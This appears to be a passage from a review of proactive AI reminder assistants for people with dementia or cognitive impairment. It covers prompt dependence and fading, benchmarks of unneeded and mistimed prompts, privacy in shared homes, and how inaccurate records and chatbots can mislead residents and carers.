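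A voice assistant might suit people who struggle with a tablet. Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, tested one with 30 people who reported having dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Half set two or three goals with a psychologist, such as attending a weekly activity, and received prompts from an Amazon Echo Show for 12 weeks. Nine of the 15 met or exceeded their goals. The control group set no goals, so some of that success could be due to the meeting with the psychologist rather than the prompts. People with the device reported using more memory strategies than the control group, but carers saw no difference in everyday functioning.

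Part of the benefit may come from having any memory aid at all. The Carlat Report's *smartphone apps benefit memory and quality of life* describes a four-week trial in which 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia learned to make their own reminders, half with a reminder app and half with a voice recorder. Yiannis and colleagues note that users of both kinds of app reported better memory for planned tasks.

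Just-in-time prompts are meant to arrive when a person needs a suggestion and can act on it. Brill, Vinay and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Smartphone-Based ... Lifestyle Intervention*, tried them for two weeks with 15 people who had memory complaints or mild cognitive impairment. Participants answered 81% of the conversations the phone app started and reported doing 69% of the suggested activities. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of those activities the prompts caused.

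There is less evidence for people with an intellectual disability. In one supported-living trial, 22 people received smart speakers and 22 did not. Most users felt more able to do things for themselves, but scores for agency and wellbeing did not change significantly. Some people had trouble pronouncing or remembering the commands, and users and staff asked for more training.

Research in assisted living is also small in scale. *A reminder system for independence in dementia care* (Jönsson, Ornstein and colleagues, 2019) is a case study in one facility. In *Assistive technologies at home for people with a memory disorder*, eight nurses tried assistive devices and alarms in the care of five people. Groups this small can't show how often prompts would help across a whole housing scheme.

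### How many of these systems learned from the person?

Of the eight systems in the table, only COACH used a person's past responses to adjust its prompts.

| System or study | What led to a prompt | Did it adapt to the person's history? |
|---|---|---|
| iPad app (Cannings and colleagues) | A fixed series of tasks and steps | No |
| COACH (Mihailidis and colleagues) | An estimate from camera images that the resident needed help | Yes, when choosing how much help to give |
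| MindMate (McGoldrick and colleagues) | A time that the researcher entered | No |
| SmartPrompt (Hackett and colleagues) | A time set in advance | No |
| Tablet app (Ghani and colleagues) | A schedule of medicines and appointments | No |
| Voice assistant (Yiannis and colleagues) | Times chosen in a meeting with a psychologist | No |
| Just-in-time prompts (Brill and colleagues) | Fixed rules and the person's current answers | No |
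| Smart speakers in supported living | Mostly the person's own commands | No |

Even COACH did not learn when a resident usually washed her hands; a carer took her to the sink and asked her to start. These studies support spoken instructions, small steps and scheduled reminders, but they provide no direct evidence that prompts work better when a system learns a resident's routine and times them to it than when the same prompts are given at a fixed time.

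The eWare system comes closer to that kind of assistant. It combines the social robot Tessa with door contacts and other sensors, and uses their data to generate spoken reminders. Cannings and colleagues describe a six-month pilot with nine people with dementia and their carers. The results were promising, but the system did little to reduce the burden on carers.

### Telling reliance from prompt dependence

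A person relies on a prompt if she does worse without it. Prompt dependence is narrower. It means she has come to wait for a prompt before doing something she could do, or learn to do, by herself. Researchers can distinguish the two only by comparing what she does without prompts before and after a period of using them.

The COACH trial allows a rough comparison because Mihailidis and colleagues switched the system off again after the first ten washes with it. The table shows the average number of steps, out of five, that each resident with moderate dementia completed without human help.

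| Resident | Off, first time | On, first time | Off, second time | On, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 92 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Four of the five residents did worse when COACH was switched off, so they had relied on it to some extent. Mihailidis and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from using the device, not from learning the task. But nobody fell far below their original level, and two did better than they had at the start, so ten washes with COACH had not noticeably reduced what these residents could do without it. Two weeks may be too short, though, for someone to develop a habit of waiting for prompts.

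Ghani and colleagues' trial lasted much longer, and scores for daily living fell by about the same amount with and without the app. That is mildly reassuring, but half of the users whose use was recorded opened the app at most 125 times in the first year, or about once every three days. An assistant that speaks several times a day could have a stronger effect.

The partner of one of the men who used MindMate noticed that he was more confused after the study began, and attributed this to the app, particularly the times when reminders failed to arrive. A single report can't establish the cause, but we would expect this if he had begun to rely on reminders that didn't always arrive.

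### How fading works

Behavioural researchers have studied prompt dependence for decades, mostly while teaching people with an intellectual disability or autism. They found that a learner may respond only to the prompt and take little notice of the ordinary cue for an action, such as a door closing or a kettle switching off, so the learner no longer acts once the prompts end. Fading addresses this by gradually weakening or delaying the prompt until the person responds to the cue alone.

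Suppose a man with an intellectual disability wants to learn to lock his front door when he leaves for work. His carer could fade her prompts like this:

1. She chooses the cue he should eventually respond to, which is the sound of the door closing.
2. She watches for a week without prompting, to find out how often he already remembers.
3. She begins with a prompt that nearly always works. As soon as the door closes, she says, "Lock the door."
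4. After several successes in a row, she waits five seconds before speaking, and later ten. She praises him most when he acts before she speaks.
5. She shortens the prompt to "What's next?" and then to a glance at his keys.
6. If he forgets twice in a row, she goes back one step.
7. Once he regularly locks the door without a prompt, she stops. She checks again a month later, on a day when someone else is supporting him.

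The right speed varies from person to person. If the carer moves too quickly, the resident practises leaving the door unlocked, and if she moves too slowly, he may learn to wait for her. Step 4 delays the prompt, whereas Holder and Cook's first prompt usually comes before the person would have acted without it. COACH is meant to prompt people only when they need help, which gives them more chance to act on their own, but its designers did not aim to phase out the prompts.

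### Why a system rewarded for completed tasks keeps prompting

Suppose the man locks his door on 95% of days with a prompt and 70% without one. An assistant that gets one point for each day he locks it will prompt him every day. Now suppose that 20 days without prompts would gradually raise his unprompted rate from 70% to 95%. He would lock the door on about 82.5% of those days, so the assistant would lose 20 × 0.125 = 2.5 points by not prompting him. It would never recover them, because afterwards he would lock the door on 95% of days with or without a prompt. Planning further ahead would not change its choice, because its reward gives no value to his independence.

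With a small penalty of 0.05 points for each prompt, fading would eventually score higher than continuing to prompt. Staying silent for 20 days would save one point, reducing the loss to 1.5, and each later day of silence would save another 0.05, so fading would break even after 30 more days. A bandit algorithm, which considers each day separately, would still prompt, because 0.95 − 0.05 is more than 0.70.

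A designer could instead give 1.5 points when he locks the door unprompted. Not prompting would then earn an average of 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05 points, so even a bandit algorithm would not prompt him, but the door would be left unlocked more often in the meantime. Using the same reward for essential medicines would be dangerous.

The assistant must also be able to give no prompt, an option that Chang and colleagues' meal-reminder bandit algorithm lacked. The algorithm could learn to use music and a voice if people ate more often with them, but it could not learn whether people had stopped needing either.

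### When relying on a prompt is the right outcome

Fading assumes that a person can learn a task and retain it, but dementia can undermine both. Fading also involves some failures, and a resident who can't remember yesterday's practice may experience them only as repeated mistakes. McGoldrick and colleagues treat reminders as a way around memory loss, and they did not expect any lasting effect on memory after the study. On this view, a resident can rely on reminders every day, as people rely on glasses, without having failed to learn.

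People who rely on prompts can still become less dependent on others, because for many people the realistic alternative to a prompt is having someone else take over. One woman in Cannings and colleagues' sandwich experiment had been making her husband's lunch, but after watching him follow the prompts, she planned to let him make it himself. The partner of a MindMate user said she usually told him everything he needed to do, and that the app gave him "a sense of independence".

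However, dementia doesn't rule out learning. The review *Using Living Labs to Explore Needs and Solutions for Older Adults* describes a 68-year-old woman with semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of words and objects. She used a device called SemAssist to follow the same recipe several times over a year. She made fewer mistakes with it and began to cook more of her own meals. *Algorithmic Spaced Retrieval Enhances Long-Term Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, a 2024 pilot study, found a benefit from practising recall at intervals set by an algorithm. Some people can also create their own cues. Lee, Shelton and colleagues found in *An implementation intention strategy can improve prospective memory in older adults* that making a specific plan helped people with very mild Alzheimer's disease remember what they intended to do. Such a plan might be, "When I put down my breakfast cup, I will take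 my tablets."

Whether to fade a prompt or keep it therefore depends on the task as well as the diagnosis. Fading makes sense when the person wants to do the task alone, seems able to learn it, and can safely make a few mistakes. The man learning to lock his door may meet all three conditions if a carer is there to check the door. If he also has epilepsy, the reminder for his tablets should probably stay, because a missed dose could cause a seizure.

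A brief "What's next?" may be enough for a woman with early dementia who still makes her own tea, and a full set of instructions could make her wait for each step. A year later, she may need those instructions. Prompts may have to become stronger over time in a progressive illness, so a system should be able to strengthen them as well as fade them. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest introducing COACH early, while it can still learn how a person prefers to wash.

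Before changing the prompts, a carer needs to know what the resident can do without them. For low-risk tasks, the carer can occasionally leave out a prompt and watch what happens. This is a simpler version of the trials that withhold prompts at random. For essential medicines, a resident can safely keep relying on prompts only if someone notices when one fails to arrive. The MindMate users reported 11 faults, including reminders that came at the wrong time or not at all.

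## When do prompts become intrusive?

An assistant that is usually right about what a resident has forgotten can still intrude in four ways. It may speak too often, or give a useful reminder at a bad moment, such as during a phone call. It may also remind the resident about something they have already dealt with, or mention their medication in front of a neighbour. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that measure the first three problems, but the benchmarks described here do not account for who else can hear a message.

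### How many unneeded prompts would a resident hear?

Li and colleagues tested ProactMem on their own benchmark, ProactiveStream. In the home part, the assistant decides at the end of each sensor record whether to speak. Each day has 28 records of 50 minutes and one of 40, which makes 29 decision points per home per day, or 1,624 across four homes over 14 days. The researchers judged that a prompt was warranted at 190 of them, or about 3.4 per home per day.

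The rates reported earlier for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three OpenAI models in the test, translate into counts as follows:

- A recall of 73.7% means that ProactMem gave 140 of the 190 warranted prompts.
- A precision of 48.6% means that those 140 were part of a total of 288, so 148 were unneeded.
- Silence was right at 1,434 decision points, and 148 of 1,434 is the intrusion rate of 10.3%.

The daily figures in the table are the totals divided by 56 (four homes for 14 days). The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, are calculated from its intrusion rate of 7.5% and its combined score for precision and recall.

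| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted prompts given, per home per day | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Warranted prompts missed, per home per day | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unneeded prompts, per home per day | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Unneeded prompts per day across 40 flats | 106 | 77 |

Two or three unneeded prompts a day may be less tolerable than they sound, because many of the decision points fall at night, when silence is usually the easy choice. If ProactMem correctly stays silent at all ten or so decision points between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., all of its unneeded prompts fall in the resident's waking hours, and its intrusion rate during those hours is about 17%.

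A low intrusion rate can also mean that an assistant rarely gives prompts at all. When Li and colleagues gave the same model Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, its intrusion rate was only 7.3%, but it gave just 17.4% of the warranted prompts. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, a 2026 benchmark of assistants that watch live video, found a similar problem in models trained to be proactive. They gave fewer redundant responses than other models but sometimes failed to respond when they should have.

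All these counts depend on who decides whether a prompt was warranted. Li and colleagues had a second team of three people independently label 150 consecutive decision points from one home. The first team had judged a prompt warranted at 28 of these points. The second team judged one warranted at only 15 of those 28, and at no others. ProactMem generated 39 prompts in this period, of which about 59% were warranted by the first team's labels but only 38% by the second team's. Neither team could ask the residents. The sensor data dates from 2011 and 2012, and the residents never heard a prompt.

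The number of unneeded prompts also rises with the number of times an assistant checks whether to speak. *Speak When You See It* (2026) tested models that watch someone carry out a task and decide every five seconds whether to raise an alarm, which they should do only if the person makes a mistake. Qwen3.8-Max raised at least one false alarm in 52.9% of correctly performed steps. With independent checks and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, an assistant would raise at least one in 46% of error-free steps lasting a minute. An assistant in smart glasses, which can check every few seconds, therefore needs a much lower intrusion rate per check than one that checks every 50 minutes.

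For this reason, a care provider would do better to limit the number of unneeded prompts per day than the intrusion rate. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) likewise treats the acceptable level of false alarms as a decision for each deployment. With a limit of two unneeded prompts a day, ProactMem would pass with GPT-5.6 Sol and fail with GPT-5.6 Luna. The provider could then choose the passing system that misses the fewest needs.

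### Choosing the moment

A reminder can be correct and still come at the wrong time. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MemoProBench, to study correctness and timing separately. Each test combines a short first-person video with an invented year of memories for the person wearing the camera. In one, the wearer is looking at caffeine tablets, and the memories include sleeping badly after taking some a week earlier. The year contains about 950 events on average, and the memories that justify the reminder make up about 0.2% of the text.

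Each video has one time window in which the reminder would be useful, and trained annotators checked these windows. A message counts as early if it comes before the window and late if it comes more than two seconds after the window closes. The benchmark also records whether the assistant speaks more than once. A test is fully correct only if the assistant speaks exactly once, inside the window, with a suitable message.

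Zeng and colleagues varied how much help the model received on 150 of these tests. They either supplied the relevant memory or relied on an ordinary search to find it. They also showed the model this material either only during the useful window, which indicated when to speak, or throughout, which left the timing to the model. The table gives the share of tests that GPT-5.3-Chat got fully correct.

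| | Moment supplied | Model chose the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant memory supplied | 96% | 38% |
| Search had to find the memory | 15% | 8% |

The model could write a suitable reminder almost every time if it was given the right memory at the right moment. When it had to choose the moment itself, its score fell to 38%, even with the right memory in view. Having to search for the memory lowered its score even more. When it had to do both, as it would in a resident's home, it was fully correct in only 8% of tests.

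Zeng and colleagues' own system, MemoProAgent, did better. Before the model sees a memory, a separate step checks whether the memory justifies an interruption, not just whether it relates to what the wearer is looking at. After further training, the best version was fully correct in 42.4% of tests. It spoke too early in 19.3% and too late in 4.0%. Zeng and colleagues also ran 150 tests in which nothing in the memories justified speaking. The assistant still spoke in 77.3% of these with an ordinary search and in 14.0% with the trained version of MemoProAgent.

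These results may overstate how well the systems perform, because the useful window takes up about a third of the video on average. Useful moments are much further apart in a resident's day, so a system has far more time to speak too early.

Newer models have the same tendency. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 simulated everyday situations, and 20 annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses judged acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.8%, partly because it took no action in only 2.5% of cases. Of the responses the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far, and early responses were almost three times as common as late ones. Across all ten models, only 53.3% of responses about health and wellbeing were acceptable.

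In live video, however, models often react late. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) reports that between 67% and 93% of interventions started late, depending on the model family, typically by 1 to 3.5 seconds. Some models miss the moment altogether. In *Omni-Life* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Live answered 78% of direct questions accurately but spoke up at only 3.4% of the moments that called for it. So an assistant can judge too early that a need exists and still react too slowly to something it sees. A three-second delay hardly matters for a reminder to take tablets, but it matters a great deal if the resident is reaching for a hot pan.

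Assistants can also mistime their speech during a conversation. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) notes that voice assistants often wait a fixed time for an answer, so they may interrupt someone who speaks slowly, as some people with dementia do.

### When plans change

The right time for a reminder can change after a resident has mentioned her plans. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests how well AI models handle such changes, using an adaptation of Virtual Week, a psychological test in the style of a board game. A model goes through 80 steps over seven simulated days. At each step, it chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of 81 scored tasks is due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Updates cancel, move or alter some of the tasks. The main score, F1, combines precision and recall, so a model can't do well by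 acting all the time or by never acting.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. In the best set-up, the models averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. The models did much worse on tasks affected by updated plans, where no set-up averaged more than 47.2%.

Nudging the models to check for new information did not solve the problem. When the software nudged them every 30 simulated minutes, the eight models together took 489 actions that were not due, compared with 178 when each model could choose whether and how often to be nudged. The half-hourly nudges gave the best result on changed plans by a small margin, but the average score fell to 57.8%.

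Later systems have raised the scores. Pro-Memory, the system from Bei and colleagues that stores a person's goals separately from the messages about them, reached 76.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) reports the highest score, 82.9%, for a system using DeepSeek-Chat. For each intention, the system records the action, the condition that makes it due, and whether it is pending, done or cancelled. Ordinary code keeps these records, and the language model only interprets what is happening. In the simulated week, the system still took seven actions that were not due, about one a day, and missed 22% of the tasks that had changed.

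Giving a model more memory can make it more intrusive. In Zhao and Wu's tests, DeepSeek-Chat took about five unwarranted actions over the week with no separate memory store, and about 46 with a simple search over past records. Bei and colleagues describe how this happens in a simulated case where the task was to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems found the plan when a related event came up, and proposed the call too early. After an update cancelled the call, one of them proposed it again. The same error could prompt a resident to get ready for a hospital appointment that the clinic has moved to next week.

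### Repeating a prompt

Many of ProactMem's excess prompts were repeats. Li and colleagues examined the 39 prompts it gave in the home that the second team reviewed. Seventeen (44%) repeated earlier help without a new reason, while only six matched no need at all. ProactMem's filter did not stop the repeats, perhaps because it can let a similar prompt through when the resident changes rooms, which a resident who is up and about does often.

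Zeng and colleagues found more extreme repetition when they gave GPT-5.3-Chat the wearer's history without any search or filter. The model gave the right reminder at the right time at least once in 83.9% of tests, but it spoke more than once in 99.9%. It would have scored highly on an evaluation that counted only useful reminders.

An assistant can repeat itself less if it keeps track of what it has already said. When Zeng and colleagues hid MemoProAgent's earlier messages from it, the share of fully correct tests fell from 37.3% to 8.0%. Bei and colleagues found that unwarranted actions increased when they stopped Pro-Memory from removing one-off goals after acting on them.

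MemoProBench counts any second reminder as a failure, which makes sense for a healthy person wearing smart glasses but not for many residents with dementia. For them, a repeat is right if the task still matters and they have not done it. An assistant that can't detect whether a resident has taken her tablets may therefore nag her if it repeats the reminder, or leave her without help she needs if it doesn't. Better sensing of completed tasks would reduce both errors but would require closer monitoring.

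### When other people can hear

When an assistant gives a prompt through a kitchen speaker, everyone in the room hears it. In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) tried a reminder system on tablet computers in the homes of two people with dementia. The carers chose the reminders and their times, so the system did not learn when to speak, but its messages reached the household as a proactive assistant's would. In a house shared by several generations, relatives noticed the reminders and acted on them. The granddaughter of the man with dementia called the system "a reminder for the whole house" and was glad of the help.

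At first, the man did not always realise that the messages were for him, and his granddaughter wondered whether he thought the sound came from the television. When the spoken message included his name, he understood that it was for him. In a group home, however, including a name would also make a prompt more revealing, because a message such as "John, it's time to change your pad" would tell everyone within earshot who needs help and with what.

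The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. A vaguer prompt such as "John, time for your morning routine" reveals less, but he may not know what to do. A tablet in his bedroom is more private, but he may be in the kitchen when he needs the reminder. The assistant could also hold back sensitive messages when he has company, but it would have to detect visitors, which motion sensors can't do reliably. For the most sensitive topics, it may be better to leave the reminder to a carer, who can see who is in the room.

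### What unneeded prompts do to people

The benchmarks count unneeded prompts but do not measure their effect on the people who hear them. Li and colleagues state that measuring the burden on recipients would need a separate study. Some clues come from research with people, mostly interviews and small trials.

People without dementia also find unrequested prompts annoying. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes an AI helper for a computer game. Four of the ten players complained about help they had not requested. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. One said the helper gave feedback every time he made a change, even if he had not finished. More accurate advice would not have satisfied him. Someone in a care home also has less freedom to switch off an assistant than a game player does.

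People may also stop noticing prompts, a process known as habituation. In *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants*, a study of family carers and professionals, a son described putting signs around the house for his mother. She took notice at first but in time "started ignoring them". He suggested using two or three recordings by different relatives and changing them each week so that the message would seem new. That might work for his mother, but one of Chang and colleagues' care experts warned that changing signals can confuse people. A compromise would be to keep the wording the same and change only the voice, though a carer would need to watch how the resident responds.

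Some of the people with dementia interviewed for *Does assistive technology contribute to safety among home-dwelling older adults?* had put devices in a drawer to avoid their sounds, and then forgotten they had them. If the same device suggests walks and serves as an emergency alarm, a resident who puts it away because the suggestions are annoying could lose the alarm too.

In Lai and Mihailidis's study of two homes, habituation is hard to distinguish from other reasons for not responding. In the first home, the system gave 144 reminders in four weeks, or about five a day, and the household acknowledged 83% of them. In the second, it gave 979 in eight weeks, or more than 17 a day, and the household acknowledged 26%. The larger number of reminders may have worn people out. But the second man was often away from home or did a task after the reminder had disappeared from the screen, and both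 men had trouble with the touchscreens. His wife also said the system was "a reminder for me, not for him", so a reminder that got no response could still have helped by prompting her to check.

An unneeded prompt can distress a resident with dementia as well as annoy them. The second man became frustrated when the system reminded him of tasks he believed he had already done. His wife said the reminders confused him and could feel to him like "you forced me to do something". Unneeded prompts also upset some residents in the COACH handwashing trial. These accounts are too few to show how common such distress is, but they suggest that a single limit for a whole housing scheme would be too strict for some residents and too lax for others.

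The most dangerous result of unneeded prompts would be that a resident ignores an important one. In the home test, slightly more than half of ProactMem's prompts with GPT-5.6 Luna were unneeded, so a resident who learned to ignore the voice would be right more often than not. She would also ignore the reminder about her epilepsy tablets if it came in the same voice as the suggestions for a walk. Staff who receive a copy of every prompt could start ignoring them too.

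A provider could reduce this risk by separating essential reminders from other prompts. Essential reminders could have their own sound, or a relative's recorded voice, and come at times that a carer has set. Some could follow explicit rules instead of learned patterns. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) describes a system that stores facts about a person as program code and checks them against rules, such as whether a newly prescribed drug conflicts with a known allergy. The system raised the right alert in all 40 standard test scenarios and in 85% of 20 harder ones. Those figures measure recall, so a provider would also need to know how many unneeded alerts the rules produce. Learned suggestions could have a separate daily limit, and a resident who finds them irritating could turn them off without losing her essential reminders.

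## When do prompts mislead?

Sensors and screens record movements and taps, but a prompt usually concerns what someone has done or still has to do. The assistant must infer this from the recorded data, so it can give a misleading prompt even when the data are accurate. These prompts are accidental, unlike the deception that some carers use to spare a resident distress.

### How an accurate record leads to a false prompt

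In each of these invented cases, the record is correct and the prompt is false.

| What the record shows | What really happened | False prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the microwave at 12:30 | A housemate made lunch, and the resident has eaten nothing | "You've had lunch, so how about a walk?" |
| She went out at 9:00 on each of the last eight Tuesdays | Her day centre has moved the session to Thursdays | "It's time to leave for the day centre" |
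| No readings from the bathroom since 7:00 | The sensor's battery is flat, and she has washed | "You haven't washed this morning" |
| She tapped "Done" at 8:32 | She wanted to clear the screen, and her tablets are still in the box | "You took your tablets at 8:32" |
| Her doctor stopped her water tablet, and a nurse told her to take her iron tablet with food | A language model merged the two notes | "Take your water tablet with your breakfast" |

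Better equipment would prevent some of these errors. If the bathroom sensor sends a regular signal even when nobody moves, the assistant can tell a flat battery from an empty room. A wristband could show which housemate made lunch, but both would have to accept closer monitoring. No sensor can detect that the day centre has changed its timetable, so somebody has to tell the assistant.

Merged notes are a risk whenever a language model maintains the record. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps rewriting its own notes. GPT-5.4 first solved all 19 puzzles in a set without notes. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its notes after each one with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the puzzles when it used the notes. Performance did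 not drop like this when the model wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

The models in these tests grouped experiences that did not belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a care record, "takes a painkiller when her hip hurts" could become "takes a painkiller", and the assistant might then remind her to take one every day. Puzzles are very different from care records, so the results can't show how often this would happen. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and not rewriting the notes after every event. ProactMem keeps exact events for at most 72 hours, so a carer who doubts an older summary may have nothing to check it against.

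### When "Done" does not mean done

Lai and Mihailidis's study of two homes shows how far acknowledging a reminder can diverge from completing the task. Their system, Remindful, lets the person tap "Done", "Do Later" or "Not Done", and sends carers alerts, daily reports and longer-term summaries. The household where a man lived with his granddaughter acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders, and the one where a man lived with his wife acknowledged 252 of 979.

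Neither figure measures how many tasks the men completed. The granddaughter noticed that her grandfather sometimes marked a reminder as done without doing the task. While she was at work, notifications reassured her that he was "up and active". But other relatives also acted on the reminders, so some of the logged activity may not have been his.

In the couple's flat, the system counted a task as a miss if the husband did it after the reminder had disappeared. His wife occasionally corrected the record because "definitely he did it", but she was ill herself and had little time to review reports. The 727 reminders without an acknowledgement therefore include an unknown number of completed tasks. Across the study, Lai and Mihailidis also found reminders that came at the wrong time after the clocks changed, and at least one bedroom iPad that did not work. The wife said she couldn't tell whether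 a miss meant a fault, a refusal or a late tap.

These errors affected the husband as well as the log. His wife recalled that when the system reminded him of a task he believed he had finished, he would protest that he had done it and the system was telling him he hadn't. Then he would add, "I have no idea what I really do." The study does not establish whether he was right each time, but if he was, the reminder had made him doubt a true memory.

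An assistant could keep some of these errors out of later prompts by storing "tapped Done" and "took tablets" separately, and recording the second only when it has other evidence, such as a carer's observation.

### A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no"

Some systems try to record the action itself. *MemPal* (Maniar, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant with a camera that hangs from the wearer's neck and points towards the hands. An AI model turns the images into a written diary, and the wearer can ask questions about it aloud. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Assistive Technology Offers Potential to Support Older Adults with Independent Living*, the assistant's messages include "You already took your medicine an hour ago."

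Maniar and colleagues tested MemPal with 15 people aged 62 to 96 in their own homes. Three had mild cognitive impairment. The main test was finding lost objects, and 72% of MemPal's 92 spoken answers were correct. In 24% of cases it had misidentified an object. Accuracy ranged from 29% for one participant to 100% for three others. When the analysis excluded MemPal's wrong answers, people found more objects with it than without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when those answers were included.

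Participants also tried safety reminders, such as a question about whether they had turned off the stove. Of 33 reminders, 28 were correct. MemPal detected no activity in four cases and the wrong activity in one. Maniar and colleagues did not formally test whether MemPal could report past actions such as taking medicine, so its accuracy for the message about medicine is unknown.

Even a correct diary entry can leave out the fact that matters. One published entry records that the wearer "is turning a stove knob", but not whether she turned it on or off. MemPal stores text instead of images, which protects privacy but leaves no picture to check.

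Suppose a resident asks whether she has taken her tablet. A wrong "yes" may lead her to miss a dose, and a wrong "no" may lead her to take two. Let q be the probability that she has taken it, M the harm of a missed dose, D the harm of a double dose, and K the cost of having someone check. If she acts on whatever she hears, the average costs are:

- (1 − q)M for answering "yes"
- qD for answering "no"
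- K for asking a carer to check

Answering "yes" is therefore only better than checking if q > 1 − K/M, and answering "no" is only better than checking if q < K/D. The table uses invented values, with K = 2.

| Type of medicine | M | D | Answer "yes" if q is | Answer "no" if q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to miss | 100 | 20 | Above 98% | Below 10% |
| Dangerous to double | 20 | 100 | Above 90% | Below 2% |

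An assistant that is 85% sure she took the tablet should ask for a check in both cases. Using the same confidence threshold for every medicine would be wrong, because which mistake is more harmful depends on the drug. A pharmacist could help set the values. K would be much higher at night in a flat with no staff nearby.

A wrong "yes" is also harder to discover than a wrong "no", because it gives the resident no reason to check her pill box. A wrong "no" may send her to the box, where an empty compartment could reveal the error. For a stove, a wrong "yes" is almost always worse, because it could leave a burner on, whereas a wrong "no" only makes her walk to the kitchen.

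In MemPal's small test, missed activities outnumbered misidentified ones by four to one. This suggests that an assistant that treated an empty diary as proof that an activity hadn't happened would probably wrongly answer "no" more often than "yes".

Other people may also use the diary to settle disagreements. One tester, Sharon, cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease who argued about whether he had eaten. She told MIT Media Lab that asking MemPal whether she had made him dinner would "save us so many arguments". It might, but if the diary wrongly showed that he had eaten, he could go without dinner. Looking for used plates in the sink would be a useful second check.

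### Can a false prompt change what a resident remembers?

A false prompt could do more harm than a single missed dose if the resident later remembers its content as something that happened. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI conversation and false memories, though the technology it tested is now old. In the experiment, 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question, for example, mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

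Chan and colleagues instructed one chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, even when the answers were wrong. People who had talked to it later gave false answers to 36.4% of questions about the five details, compared with 21.6% for people who had answered the chatbot's questions in a written survey and 10.8% for a control group that had not seen those questions. A week later, the chatbot group's figure was almost unchanged at 36.8%, while the control group's had risen to 20.4%. The chatbot group was also still more confident in its false memories than the control group.

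MIT Media Lab summarises two follow-up experiments that appeared in 2025. In one, 180 people read an article and then either read a summary, discussed the article with a chatbot or did neither. A chatbot that included false information caused more false recollections than a misleading summary. In the other, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the originals or altered versions. AI-generated videos made from edited photographs led to about twice as many false recollections as the originals.

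These experiments used deliberate misinformation about events that mattered little to the participants. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the article experiment tested only immediate recall of material with no particular personal relevance. A resident may remember her own breakfast better than a robbery involving strangers, or, if she has dementia, she may hardly remember it at all. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a false prompt could alter a resident's memory, but they can't show how often this would happen.

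*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) studied a related mistake, forgetting where an idea came from. The 184 participants came up with ideas and wrote about them, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were less accurate at identifying the source of work that had involved AI, especially when they and the chatbot had each contributed. They also tended to be overconfident.

The same confusion could make a false prompt harder to correct. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a resident at 9:00 that she has taken her tablets. At 10:00 her carer asks, and she says yes because she remembers hearing it. The resident seems to confirm the log, but she is only repeating what the assistant told her. To avoid this, the carer could ask what she remembers before either of them looks at the record, and also check the pill box.

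How a machine words its questions also matters. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, a chatbot asked witnesses straightforward questions soon after the event, which improved their memory in a later interview. For a resident, "What have you done since breakfast?" would be safer than "You took your tablets with your tea, didn't you?" However, someone with more advanced dementia may find an open question too difficult.

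### How false records mislead carers

Carers rely on notes as well as sensor logs, and language models now draft some of those notes. Koeszegi (2026) describes a system, developed with Austrian nursing homes, that summarises recorded conversations between care workers and residents. Twenty-four care workers and 19 residents took part, and the project recorded 40 real care interactions. Every summary contained both useful information for the care record and inaccurate or irrelevant content. The problems that Koeszegi attributes to the language model include incorrect inferences.

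Confusion between speakers was a major source of error in a 22-week trial in one home, described in *From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026). Care workers wore the recorder on their clothes, so it picked up their voices more clearly than those of softly spoken residents, and the software had difficulty telling the speakers apart. In eight reports, an average of 21% of the lines mixed up details about the care worker and the resident. If a care worker mentioned her own sore back, for example, the resident's notes might record back pain, and an assistant that used those notes could prompt the resident to rest.

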